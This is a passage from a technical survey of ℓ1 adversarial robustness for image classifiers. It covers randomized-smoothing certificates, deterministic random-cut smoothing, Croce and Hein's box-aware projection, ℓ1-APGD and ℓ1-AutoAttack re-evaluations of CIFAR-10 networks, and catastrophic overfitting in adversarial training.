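Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network with this kind of noise. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% probability, so each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed that rounding errors can also be exploited to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10. Their corrected procedure is about as fast for ordinary image files and hardly changed the certificates in their tests.

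The proof works for any underlying classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier is accurate on noisy inputs. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) tested uniform noise on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5. Certified accuracy was 69.8% for a network trained on noisy images and 10.2% for one trained only on clean images, which is about the accuracy of always predicting the same class.

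### The shape of the noise

The first ℓ1 certificates used Laplace noise, whose density in each coordinate is proportional to e^(−|z|/b). Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took the idea from the mathematics of data privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect a published statistic. If the noise goes directly onto the image, shifting the image by δ changes the density of any noisy copy by a factor of at most e^(‖δ‖₁/b). The vote share of each class changes by at most the same factor, so A stays ahead of the runner-up B if

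‖δ‖₁ < (b/2) · ln(p_A/p_B)

Teng and colleagues later derived a larger radius, −b·ln(2(1 − p_A)), for the same noise. It is the largest radius that holds for every classifier with vote share p_A.

Yang and colleagues found that for Laplace, Gaussian and uniform noise, the exact ℓ1 radius is the value that the noise in a single coordinate stays below with probability p_A. Uniform noise stays below r with probability (r + λ)/2λ, and setting this equal to p_A gives r = 2λ(p_A − ½) again. The table applies the formulas to noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, with p_B = 1 − p_A.

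| Vote share p_A | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace, exact | Laplace, privacy bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 | 1.62 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is close, and Laplace noise when it is nearly unanimous. Yang and colleagues generalized the result for close votes, proving that for images the smoothed classifier only just gets right, the best noise against ℓ1 attacks has a density that is constant on the surfaces of cubes.

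Gaussian noise has constant density on spheres and Laplace noise on the surfaces of ℓ1 balls, and these shapes put both at a disadvantage against ℓ1 attacks. When a solid shape moves a tiny distance, the volume that leaves its old position is that distance times the area of the shape's shadow in the direction of travel. The most damaging ℓ1 shifts lie along the axes, at the corners of the ℓ1 ball, so the best shape has a small shadow along every axis. A square of area 1 with sides parallel to the axes casts a shadow of length 1, compared with 1.13 for a disc of the same area and 1.41 for a square standing on its corner. In 3,072 dimensions, the shadow of a shape with volume 1 is 1 for a cube, about 1.65 for a ball and about 2.7 for an ℓ1 ball.

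In practice, the best choice of noise also depends on how well a network can learn to classify images with that noise added, since this affects the vote share. Yang and colleagues therefore trained networks for each type of noise, and uniform noise beat Laplace at every ℓ1 radius they reported. On ImageNet, it certified 42% of images at radius 2, compared with 26% for Laplace. Other noise distributions with cube-shaped level surfaces did about as well as uniform noise but no better, which suggests that the cube shape matters more than the exact density.

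### Removing the randomness

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, replaced added noise with random cuts. For each coordinate, they pick a cutting point s uniformly between 0 and 2λ, with λ at least ½ in the simplest version. If s is below 1, it cuts the range from 0 to 1 into two pieces, and the coordinate's value becomes the midpoint of the piece that contains it. If s is 1 or more, there is no cut and the value becomes ½. With s = 0.4, for instance, a value of 0.3 becomes 0.2 and a value of 0.9 becomes 0.7.

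Two images give different results in coordinate i only if the cut falls between their two values, which happens with probability |δᵢ|/2λ. The chance that they differ anywhere is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖δ‖₁/2λ, the same bound as before. This bound holds even if the cuts are not independent, so a single random number can set all of them, each at a fixed offset from it. An 8-bit image needs only 2λ × 255 positions for this number, or 1,530 when λ = 3. Trying them all gives the exact vote, which removes sampling error and the risk of a false certificate that comes with it.

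This shortcut does not work with added noise. In Levine and Feizi's counterexample, two coordinates always receive the same noise, and the classifier answers A if the first exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The noise cancels when the coordinates are subtracted, so A gets every vote on the image (0.8, 0.2) and none on (0.6, 0.4). If the guarantee held with λ = ½, this ℓ1 change of 0.4 would shift at most 40% of the votes.

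Exact votes also help when no class has a majority. Sampling methods usually count all the votes not credited to A as votes for a single rival, so they certify nothing if p_A is ½ or less. With exact votes, the certified radius is λ(p_A − p_B), where p_B is the runner-up's share. If A has 45% of the votes, the runner-up has 20%, and λ = 3, the radius is 0.75.

The cuts have a second advantage at high noise levels. When λ = 3, five sixths of the colour values become exactly ½, which a network can easily learn to ignore. Uniform noise removes the information from the same share of values but scatters them between −2 and 3.

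The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ1 radii. The first row is from Lin and colleagues' re-run of the privacy bound, the next three are from Yang and colleagues, and the last two are from Levine and Feizi. Stability training penalises a network when its outputs differ between clean and noisy copies of an image.

| Method | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, privacy bound | 55.7% | 33.2% | 17.0% | 6.4% | – |
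| Laplace, exact radius | 61% | 39% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| Uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| Uniform, stability training | 70% | 60% | 47% | 39% | 28% |
| Random cuts | 72.3% | 63.1% | 51.3% | 42.7% | 33.6% |
| Random cuts, stability training | 71.2% | 61.0% | 49.4% | 42.7% | 36.5% |

Both Yang et al. and Levine and Feizi chose the best noise level separately for each radius, so no single network achieves all the results in a table row. The network that achieved 36.5% classified only 55.0% of clean images correctly. At the highest noise level, Levine and Feizi's method took 0.41 seconds per image, compared with 13.44 seconds for sampling with uniform noise.

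These radii are far below the usual ℓ1 attack budget of 12. With uniform noise or random cuts, the radius cannot exceed λ, even if the vote is unanimous. Certifying the full budget would therefore require a λ of at least 12, and at λ = 12 the random cuts would leave information in only about 128 of the 3,072 colour values.

### Better certificates since 2021

A certificate that ignores the image box covers attacks that cannot happen. In the example with λ = 3 and p_A = 0.8, the smallest overlap for a total change of 1.8 is 0.7, reached when a single coordinate moves by 1.8. But no colour value can move by more than 1, so the attacker has to change at least two coordinates. The overlap then stays above 0.7 until the total reaches 1.96, and the certified radius grows by 9% with the same network and votes. *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*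 (Voracek and Hein, 2023) derives certificates that use the box and reports significant improvements without changing the classifier or the noise.

Lin and colleagues report far higher figures, such as 81.0% at radius 3 on CIFAR-10, but have not shown that these are valid ℓ1 certificates. Their method approximates the network as linear around the image, derives an approximate distribution for its outputs under noise, and samples votes from that distribution. Their theory covers only Gaussian noise and ℓ2 attacks, and it controls the error only when the noise barely changes the outputs. The network was trained without noise. For such networks, their table gives 9.1% at the same radius when the votes come from running the network on images with uniform noise added. They also did not compare their results with Levine and Feizi's.

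### What happens for larger p

Uniform noise suits ℓ1 so well partly because it suits other norms badly. Even after a unanimous vote, a certificate needs an overlap of more than ½. If an attacker moves all d coordinates by t, the overlap is about e^(−dt/2λ), so t has to stay below about 1.39λ/d. The ℓp norm of this shift is t·d^(1/p), so the ℓp radius that uniform noise can certify for every classifier is at most about

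1.39 · λ · d^(1/p − 1)

The limit on the radius that randomized smoothing can certify does not depend on the input dimension d for ℓ1, but it shrinks as 1/√d for ℓ2 and as 1/d for ℓ∞. For a CIFAR-10 image and λ = 3, the ℓ∞ limit is 0.0014, about a third of one brightness level. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves limits on the ℓp radius for uniform noise and several other kinds.

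Gaussian noise does better for p above 1. With standard deviation σ, it certifies an ℓ2 radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This radius does not depend on d, but the ℓ∞ radius still shrinks as 1/√d, because an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can have an ℓ2 length of ε√d. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certified networks, describes this kind of smoothing as a limit on how fast the output can change, which is set by the noise level and does not depend on the network.

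Yang and colleagues proved that no other noise can improve on this rate. Very wide noise would make any classifier robust by drowning the image, so they consider only smoothing that still leaves images a distance of 1 apart distinguishable to some classifier. Up to a constant, the ℓp radius that such smoothing can certify is then at most

min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2))

This limit stays constant as images grow if p is at most 2, and falls for larger p. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the limit is 7 times smaller for ℓ∞ and about 2.6 times smaller for ℓ4. Yang and colleagues' ℓ1 results fit the theory, since uniform noise without stability training certified 43% of CIFAR-10 images and 42% of ImageNet images at radius 2.

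The theorem applies only to methods that rely on the vote shares alone. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm that gathers more information about the network, but it is 100 times slower. The theorem also does not rule out ℓ∞ certificates for small images and budgets. According to *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), smoothing is competitive on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where it needs an ℓ2 radius of about 0.43, but not at much larger budgets. At 8/255, it would need a radius of 1.74.

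### From two certificates to every norm

Robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks can conflict, but a classifier that has both also has some protection in every ℓp norm between them. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) calculated how much protection it has.

Suppose a classifier's answer is certified for ℓ1 changes up to ε₁ and ℓ∞ changes up to ε∞, with neither ball inside the other. Without any assumption about the classifier, the answer is also safe for ℓp changes up to

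(ε∞^p + (ε₁ − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p)

With d = 3,072 and the usual budgets of 12 for ℓ1 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is 0.218, less than half the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The smallest ℓ2 change that reaches the boundary of both balls moves one coordinate by 8/255 and divides the rest of the ℓ1 budget equally among the others, at about 0.0039 each. Any larger change in the same direction lies outside both balls.

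A linear classifier gets much more. Its decision boundary is flat, so if both balls lie on one side of it, every point on a line between them does too. All these points together form the convex hull of the two balls. The largest ℓp ball that fits inside it has radius

ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^(p\*))^(1/p\*)

where p\* is the dual exponent of p and α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. The dimension does not appear.

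The formula follows from asking which weights would make the classifier most vulnerable. Let m be the score's distance from zero. The ℓ1 certificate allows no weight larger than m/ε₁, and the ℓ∞ certificate allows the weights to add up to at most m/ε∞. The total is thus enough for ε₁/ε∞ weights of the largest size, here 12 ÷ (8/255) = 382.5. The ℓ2 norm is greatest with 382 full-sized weights and one of half the size, so the sum of their squares is 382.25 times (m/12)². The ℓ2 radius is m divided by the norm of the weights:

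12 / √382.25 = 0.614

This is the figure on which the E-AT training method relies, and it is nearly three times the value for an arbitrary classifier.

For a ReLU network, the larger value applies only within the linear region around each image. Croce and Hein therefore added a training penalty, MMR-Universal, that pushes the region's edges and the decision boundary away from each training image in both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. A smoothed classifier generally has no such linear regions, so separate ℓ1 and ℓ∞ certificates for it would give only the smaller value.

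The experiments used small CIFAR-10 networks and much lower budgets than usual (2 for ℓ1, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 2/255 for ℓ∞). The table shows accuracy on clean images, accuracy after the strongest of several attacks in all three norms, and the share of images that standard verification methods could certify in all three.

| Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 11.4% | 0% |
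| Adversarial, all three norms | 64.6% | 42.9% | 0% |
| MMR-Universal | 53.0% | 36.2% | 35.4% |

The adversarially trained network looks more robust under attack, and may well be, but the verification methods could not prove any test image safe in all three norms. For the MMR-Universal network, no attack within these budgets can bring accuracy on the same test images below 35.4%.

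## The image box changes the problem, 2021

Because of the image box, an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 12 cannot use it all on one coordinate. A value of 0.9, for example, can rise by only 0.1. SLIDE and the attack of Maini and colleagues, both ℓ1 versions of PGD from 2019, applied the box only at the end of each step. They first projected the image onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipped any value below 0 or above 1.

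In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein showed that this order of operations wastes perturbation budget, sometimes nearly all of it. They derived the correct projection and steepest-ascent step for the intersection of the ℓ1 ball and the image box, and used them to design a stronger attack.

### What clipping throws away

Take an image with two coordinates, x = (0.9, 0.5), and a budget of 0.5. Suppose a step moves it to u = (1.9, 0.8), changing the coordinates by 1.0 and 0.3. The ℓ1 projection subtracts 0.5 from the first change and sets the second to zero, which gives (1.4, 0.5). Clipping then gives (1, 0.5). The final perturbation has an ℓ1 norm of 0.1, a fifth of the budget.

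The allowed point nearest to u is (1, 0.8). Its changes are 0.1 and 0.3, which give an ℓ1 norm of 0.4. The ℓ1 projection removed the second change to keep more of the first, but clipping to the image box then reduced the first anyway.

The loss can be far greater in a real image. Suppose an attack on a CIFAR-10 image has moved 24 colour values by 0.5 each, which uses the whole budget of 12. It then takes a step of size 12 along one new coordinate, which can change by only 0.5.

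| Stage | Each of the 24 old changes | New change | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by the step | 0.5 | 12 | 24 |
| After the ℓ1 projection | 0.02 | 11.52 | 12 |
| After clipping | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Exact projection instead | 0.479 | 0.5 | 12 |

Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipping to the image box removes 96% of each earlier change. The exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the box reduces each change by about 0.02 and still uses the full ℓ1 budget.

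Croce and Hein proved that the exact projection never gives a smaller ℓ1 norm than projecting and clipping. The ℓ1 projection shrinks the changes until their total is ε, but this total includes the parts outside the box. Clipping then removes those parts without restoring what the other coordinates lost. The exact projection counts only changes inside the box, so it shrinks each coordinate no more than projecting and clipping does.

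If the proposed point is over budget and its ℓ1 projection lies outside the box, the exact projection gives a strictly larger norm in nearly all cases. This holds whenever the exact projection uses the full budget or the proposed point has a valid new value in at least one coordinate.

Croce and Hein describe this as hiding part of the allowed set from the attack. Clipping keeps pulling the attack away from the edge of the ℓ1 ball, where the most damaging perturbations are likely to be. No allowed point is strictly out of reach, because both procedures leave an image that is already allowed unchanged. In a simulation with random images and gradients, steps on fewer than 50 coordinates ended far inside the ball after clipping but on its surface after the exact projection. SLIDE's usual CIFAR-10 step is in this range, since it changes 31 coordinates.

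The image box causes much less trouble for other norms. For ℓ∞, projecting and clipping is exact, because both operations treat each coordinate separately. For ℓ2, it is approximate, but an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is so small that few coordinates come near the edge of the box.

### The exact projection

Let γᵢ be the room that coordinate i has in the proposed direction, which is 1 − xᵢ for an increase and xᵢ for a decrease. The exact projection keeps the sign of each proposed change and gives it the size

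wᵢ = max(0, min(|uᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, γᵢ))

If the changes fit the budget after simple clipping, λ is 0. Otherwise λ is the number that makes the sizes add up to ε. (The paper defines the projection with "arg max", which should be "arg min", since it is looking for the nearest point.)

The formula subtracts λ from each change before capping it. Suppose the step from x = (0.9, 0.5) had led to (1.9, 1.0), changing the coordinates by 1.0 and 0.5. The first coordinate can rise by only 0.1 inside the box, so the total change there is 0.6, which is 0.1 over budget. Setting λ = 0.1 lowers the second change to 0.4 and leaves the first at 0.1, because 1.0 − 0.1 is still above its cap. Clipping first and then projecting would instead take 0.05 from each change, giving an allowed point that is further from (1.9, 1.0).

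As λ rises from zero, a coordinate that overshoots the box stays at its limit until λ reaches |uᵢ − xᵢ| − γᵢ. Its perturbation then shrinks linearly, reaching zero when λ equals |uᵢ − xᵢ|. The total perturbation falls in straight segments, with at most two bends per coordinate. To find λ, Croce and Hein's algorithm sorts the 2d bends, goes through them in order until the total falls below ε, and solves one linear equation for the exact value.

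Sorting takes most of the running time, which therefore grows as d log d, as it does for the ordinary ℓ1 projection. Wang and colleagues had found the form of the solution in 2019 but had not given an algorithm or analysed its running time. Croce and Hein learned of this earlier work after their paper was accepted. Shirian and colleagues also cap each coordinate's change by reducing γᵢ, and the same formula works.

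### The steepest step changes about 25 coordinates

The box also changes the best ℓ1 step, which would otherwise move a single coordinate. The step must now maximise ⟨w, δ⟩, where w is the gradient, subject to ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε and x + δ staying in the image box.

Each change should have the same sign as its slope, so only the sizes remain to be chosen. Every unit of budget spent on coordinate i raises the linear approximation by |wᵢ|, up to the limit set by that coordinate's room. The attacker should therefore spend on the steepest coordinate until it reaches 0 or 1, then on the next steepest, and so on until the budget runs out. Moving any budget from a steeper coordinate to a flatter one would lower the gain. (The statement of this result in the paper prints the ordering in reverse, but the proof has it right.)

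For example, let x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), w = (3, −2.9, 0.1) and ε = 1. The first coordinate can rise by 0.4 and the second can fall by 0.2. That leaves 0.4 for the third, which could rise by up to 0.5, so the best step is (0.4, −0.2, 0.4). The gain is 1.2 + 0.58 + 0.04 = 1.82. Without the box, the attacker would raise the first coordinate by 1 and gain 3.

The box also reduces the jumps that make the ℓ1 step erratic. If two of the steepest slopes swap ranks, the step doesn't change as long as the budget fills both coordinates. A swap matters only near the point where the budget runs out, and there it shifts at most 1 unit of change from one coordinate to another. Without the box, swapping the two steepest slopes shifts all 12 units. The box changes the corners of the allowed set too. At a corner that uses the full budget, every changed coordinate has reached 0 or 1, except at most one that stopped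 partway.

The number of coordinates the step changes depends on the image. Croce and Hein calculated the average for images whose colour values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The distance each value can move in the step's direction before it reaches 0 or 1 is then also uniform, so the average is the expected number of such random distances needed to reach a total of ε. For ε = 12, it is about 24.67, slightly more than 2ε.

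They also proved a simple lower bound, (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, where ⌊3ε⌋ means 3ε rounded down. For ε = 12 this is 18.5. The step changes more than m coordinates exactly when the first m rooms add up to less than 12. This is certain for m from 0 to 12. For m from 13 to 24, its probability is at least ½, because the sum of m uniform numbers is symmetric around m/2. Adding these probabilities gives an expected number of changed coordinates of at least 13 + 6 = 19, so the published formula is slightly looser.

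Real images differ from random noise, and the number of coordinates the step changes depends on their pixel values. In a uniformly grey image, every coordinate can move by 0.5, so the step changes 24 coordinates. In a purely black-and-white image, a coordinate can move by either 1 or 0, depending on the sign of its slope, so the step changes only 12.

Once an image is large enough, its size does not affect the average. For ImageNet, Croce and Hein used a budget of 60, for which the average would be about 121 of 150,528 colour values. They offer the result as a partial justification for SLIDE and the attack of Maini and colleagues, which had used larger steps as a practical shortcut. The number of coordinates SLIDE changes is close to the average for each dataset, at 31 on CIFAR-10 and, with the setting Croce and Hein chose by tuning, about 151 on ImageNet.

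### How ℓ1-APGD works

Croce and Hein's attack, ℓ1-APGD, moves the coordinates with the steepest slopes by equal amounts, as SLIDE does, but adjusts both the number of coordinates and the step size during the run. It starts by changing a fifth of all coordinates, or 614 on CIFAR-10, with a step size equal to the budget. It does not take the ideal step because changing only about 25 coordinates at a time would make slow progress in an attack with only 100 iterations. After every step, ℓ1-APGD applies the exact projection.

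The attack updates its settings every 4% of the run, which is every four iterations in a run of 100:

1. It finds the image with the highest loss so far and counts how many coordinates differ from the original. The next steps change two thirds of that number.
2. If this new number is at least 95% of the previous one, the perturbation is no longer becoming much more concentrated, so the attack divides the step size by 1.5. The step size never falls below a tenth of the budget.
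3. If the number has fallen by more than 5%, the attack resets the step size to the full budget and restarts from the best image so far.

Suppose the best perturbation changes 300 coordinates, so each of the next steps changes 200. If the best perturbation changes 291 coordinates at the next update, each step then changes 194. That is 97% of 200, so the attack reduces the step size from 12 to 8. If the number of coordinates in the best perturbation then drops to 240, each step changes 160. That is 82% of 194, so the attack returns to a step size of 12 and to the best image found. A large step is useful again because steps on fewer coordinates can reach different parts of the allowed set.

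The attack does not force its steps toward the theoretical support size, but Croce and Hein observed that by the end of a run the steps changed about 2ε coordinates on average. The number varied between networks.

The full version of the attack also starts with a budget larger than ε. Croce and Hein expect the highest losses on low-dimensional faces, which an attack can take many iterations to find. These faces lie in the interior of a larger ℓ1 ball, where they are easier to approach. The attack therefore spends the first 30% of its iterations with a budget of 3ε, the next 30% with 2ε and the last 40% with ε, which is usually 12 on CIFAR-10. At each change of budget, the exact projection moves the image into the smaller set. Only images from the last phase count as results.

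Croce and Hein tested the parts separately on two networks. Replacing clipping with the exact projection improved nearly every attack, but it helped ℓ1-APGD much more than SLIDE or the attack of Maini and colleagues, which improved only slightly. Step size probably explains the difference. In these tests SLIDE moved each selected coordinate by about 0.1, whereas a step of ℓ1 length 12 spread evenly over 30 coordinates would move each by 0.4 and often overshoot the box. Even without the larger initial budgets, ℓ1-APGD was more effective in 25 iterations than the two older attacks were in 100, and the larger budgets improved it further.

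Another experiment shows why a fixed number of coordinates is a problem. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE with five settings on 12 networks. The table gives accuracy after 100 iterations at ε = 12 for three of the networks: one that Carmon and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the MSD network of Maini and colleagues, and the gradient-masking network of Xiao and colleagues.

| Coordinates changed per step | Carmon | Maini, MSD | Xiao |
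|---|---|---|---|
| SLIDE, 3 | 41.4% | 63.6% | 28.2% |
| SLIDE, 9 | 29.9% | 58.5% | 30.1% |
| SLIDE, 31 (default) | 19.7% | 53.2% | 33.3% |
| SLIDE, 92 | 24.2% | 51.7% | 36.1% |
| SLIDE, 307 | 64.4% | 62.2% | 45.4% |
| ℓ1-APGD, adaptive | 13.1% | 49.7% | 41.4% |

The default setting was best on eight of the 12 networks, while 92 coordinates worked best on three networks and 3 coordinates on Xiao's. ℓ1-APGD beat the best of the five settings on every network except Xiao's. Its lead over SLIDE therefore does not come from a poorly chosen default, though the experiment does not separate the effect of the adaptive support size from that of the other improvements.

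### ℓ1-AutoAttack and a search without gradients

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) had already introduced AutoAttack for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Because one attack can fail where another succeeds, AutoAttack runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. In tests on more than 50 published classifiers, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than in the original papers in all but two cases.

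The ℓ1 version has the same structure:

- ℓ1-APGD on the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, with five runs of 100 iterations;
- ℓ1-APGD on a loss that compares the correct class with one chosen wrong class, again with five runs of 100 iterations;
- the targeted FAB attack, aimed at nine wrong classes with 100 iterations each;
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

Square Attack is a black-box method that needs only the network's scores. In each round it tries a random change to a square patch of the image and keeps the change if the correct class's lead over the best wrong class shrinks. When the ℓ2 version perturbs a new patch, it removes the perturbation from another to stay within the ℓ2 bound. Croce and Hein tried to adapt this version to ℓ1 by measuring the patches in the ℓ1 norm and clipping the result to the image box, but the attack performed poorly.

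They fixed it by multiplying the whole candidate perturbation by 3 before applying the exact projection. Suppose the budget is 1, the changes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the image box doesn't limit any of them. Tripling them gives 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6. The projection then subtracts 0.7 from the first two and sets the third to zero, which leaves 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Repeating this in every round concentrates the perturbation on fewer coordinates.

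At ε = 12, the new Square Attack beat the pointwise attack on all 12 networks. On Carmon's network, it reduced accuracy to 34.5%, compared with 60.8% for the pointwise attack. A third black-box method, ZO-ADMM, did worse than both on all 12. It usually found images that fooled the network but could not bring their perturbations within the ε limit in 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein had to adapt ZO-ADMM from its ℓ2 version because no ℓ1 code was available.

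### Twelve networks tested again

Croce and Hein's main experiment used 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a budget of 12. Besides the networks of Carmon, Xiao, and Maini and colleagues, it included networks from the groups of Madaan, Augustin, Engstrom, Rice and Kim, one by Xu and Yang, and one that Croce and Hein had trained with ℓ1-APGD.

With 100 iterations, ℓ1-APGD was the strongest white-box attack on every network except Xiao's, and on six of those 11 it led the second-best attack by more than four points. It was also fast, taking 27 seconds for 1,000 images on one network, compared with 25 for SLIDE, 105 for EAD (which used nine times as many iterations) and 149 for the Brendel-Bethge attack.

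Croce and Hein then gave every attack more computation. In the table, "published" is the ℓ1 robust accuracy reported in the network's original paper, if there was one. Under "older attacks", an image counts as robust only if EAD, ALMA, SLIDE, the Brendel-Bethge attack and the pointwise attack all fail on it.

| Network | Built to resist | Clean | Published | EAD alone | Older attacks | ℓ1-AutoAttack |
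|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | ℓ1 | 87.1% | – | 63.3% | 59.7% | 60.3% |
| Madaan | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 82.0% | 55.0% | 54.5% | 51.8% | 51.9% |
| Maini, avg | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 84.6% | 54.0% | 50.0% | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Maini, MSD | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 82.1% | 53.0% | 50.1% | 46.8% | 46.5% |
| Augustin | ℓ2 | 91.1% | – | 46.0% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Engstrom | ℓ2 | 91.5% | – | 36.4% | 27.1% | 26.9% |
| Rice | ℓ2 | 89.1% | – | 33.9% | 23.7% | 24.0% |
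| Xiao | ℓ∞ | 79.4% | – | 34.4% | 20.2% | 16.9% |
| Kim | ℓ∞ | 81.9% | 81.18% | 24.4% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Carmon | ℓ∞ | 90.3% | – | 26.2% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Xu and Yang | ℓ∞ | 83.8% | 59.63% | 18.1% | 6.9% | 7.6% |
| Engstrom | ℓ∞ | 88.7% | – | 12.5% | 5.1% | 4.9% |

All five published figures were too high, by 3 to 7 percentage points for the networks trained against several norms. The MSD network's accuracy, for example, fell from 53.0% to 46.5%. The accuracy of Xu and Yang's network, mentioned in the first section, fell from 59.6% to 7.6%.

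That collapse is due more to the original evaluation than to the new attacks. EAD, which was three years old when Xu and Yang published their figure, alone reduces the same network's accuracy to 18.1%. The comparison for Kim's network is less exact. Its creators could not release the original for privacy reasons, so Croce and Hein retrained it from the published code and could not reproduce its clean accuracy.

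On 11 of the 12 networks, adding FAB and Square Attack to the two ℓ1-APGD runs lowered the measured accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The exception is Xiao's network, whose layers keep only their largest activations and set the rest to zero. As the image changes, units switch on and off abruptly, so the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a larger step. The ℓ1-APGD runs left this network with 27.2% accuracy, FAB with 78.6% and Square Attack with 20.2%. The whole ensemble lowered it to 16.9%, so the gradient attacks succeeded on some images where Square Attack failed.

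### Where older attacks did better

The older attacks together beat ℓ1-AutoAttack on four of the 12 networks, by at most 0.7 points, on Xu and Yang's network. They tied on one and did worse on seven, although they used more than twice as much computation. At a budget of 8, they never beat ℓ1-AutoAttack. On two CIFAR-100 and two ImageNet networks, each side won twice, and ℓ1-AutoAttack lost by 0.2 points both times.

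The Brendel-Bethge attack was the only older attack that beat the ensemble on its own. It reduced the accuracy of Croce and Hein's network to 59.9%, compared with 60.3% for ℓ1-AutoAttack. Croce and Hein suspect that the network had slightly overfitted to ℓ1-APGD, which had produced its training images. Any standard test has this weakness, since a network trained on one of the test's attacks has an advantage.

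### The test in 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test of robustness, and *Adversarial Frontiers* calls it the de facto standard. It is less established for ℓ1. RobustBench, which ranks networks by their AutoAttack results, has leaderboards for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but none for ℓ1, so there is no comparable public ranking for new ℓ1 defences.

*Auto-ART* relies on EAD alone, a weaker test, for its ℓ1 results. Its ten networks come from the ℓ∞ leaderboard, and EAD did badly on networks of this kind in 2021. It left Carmon's network with 26.2% accuracy when the true figure was at most 8.3%. The ℓ1 weaknesses *Auto-ART* found are therefore probably worse than its results suggest.

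The strongest challenge to ℓ1-AutoAttack comes from the attack ensembles in *Adversarial Frontiers*, which search for the smallest successful perturbation of each image. One run gives robust accuracy at every budget, whereas AutoAttack needs a separate run for each. A program built the ensembles by repeatedly adding the attack that brought the most improvement per query (one forward or backward pass through the network). *Adversarial Frontiers* then tested them on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks that had not been used to choose the attacks.

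With 12,000 queries per image, the new ℓ1 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks when judged over the whole range of budgets. At the usual budgets (12 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNet), it did so on 10 of them, and the networks' measured accuracy was on average 0.6 points lower than under AutoAttack.

This small gain takes a lot of extra computation. ℓ1-AutoAttack stops on an image once it succeeds, so it needed 219 to 3,682 queries per image, depending on the network. With 4,000 queries, the new ensemble beat it at the usual budget on only two of the 13 networks. ℓ1-AutoAttack is therefore still the more efficient test for a single fixed budget, while the new ensembles are better for measuring how accuracy falls as the budget grows.

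The new ensemble also draws heavily on the old one, with three quarters of its 12,000 queries going to the minimum-norm version of ℓ1-APGD, which keeps the exact projection. But all its attacks depend on gradients, so it has no counterpart to Square Attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges that the ensemble cannot fairly evaluate defences that obscure their gradients, so a network like Xiao's still needs to be tested with a black-box attack.

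## Adversarial training that learns only one kind of sparse attack, 2019 to 2025

Adversarial training sometimes teaches a network to resist only the attack used in training. This is a known risk of training with single-step attacks under ℓ∞, but under ℓ1 it also happened with ten-step attacks. In 2020, two groups found that networks trained only on ℓ1 attacks resisted ℓ1 attacks less well than networks trained on several norms.

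### Robustness that disappears within an epoch

The kind of adversarial training that takes the least compute uses the fast gradient sign method, which makes each attacked image from a single gradient. Training may go well at first, but then accuracy under PGD collapses within one epoch while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) reports an ImageNet network that kept 38.21% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD after single-step training with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. With a budget of 6/255, accuracy under PGD was 0.08%, although the network still classified 48.55% of clean images correctly.

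A single-step attack relies on the loss gradient at the clean image, so it finds a damaging perturbation only if that gradient stays roughly the same across the set of allowed perturbations. The network can therefore lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by curving the loss surface so that the gradient at the clean image leads the attack to a harmless perturbation.

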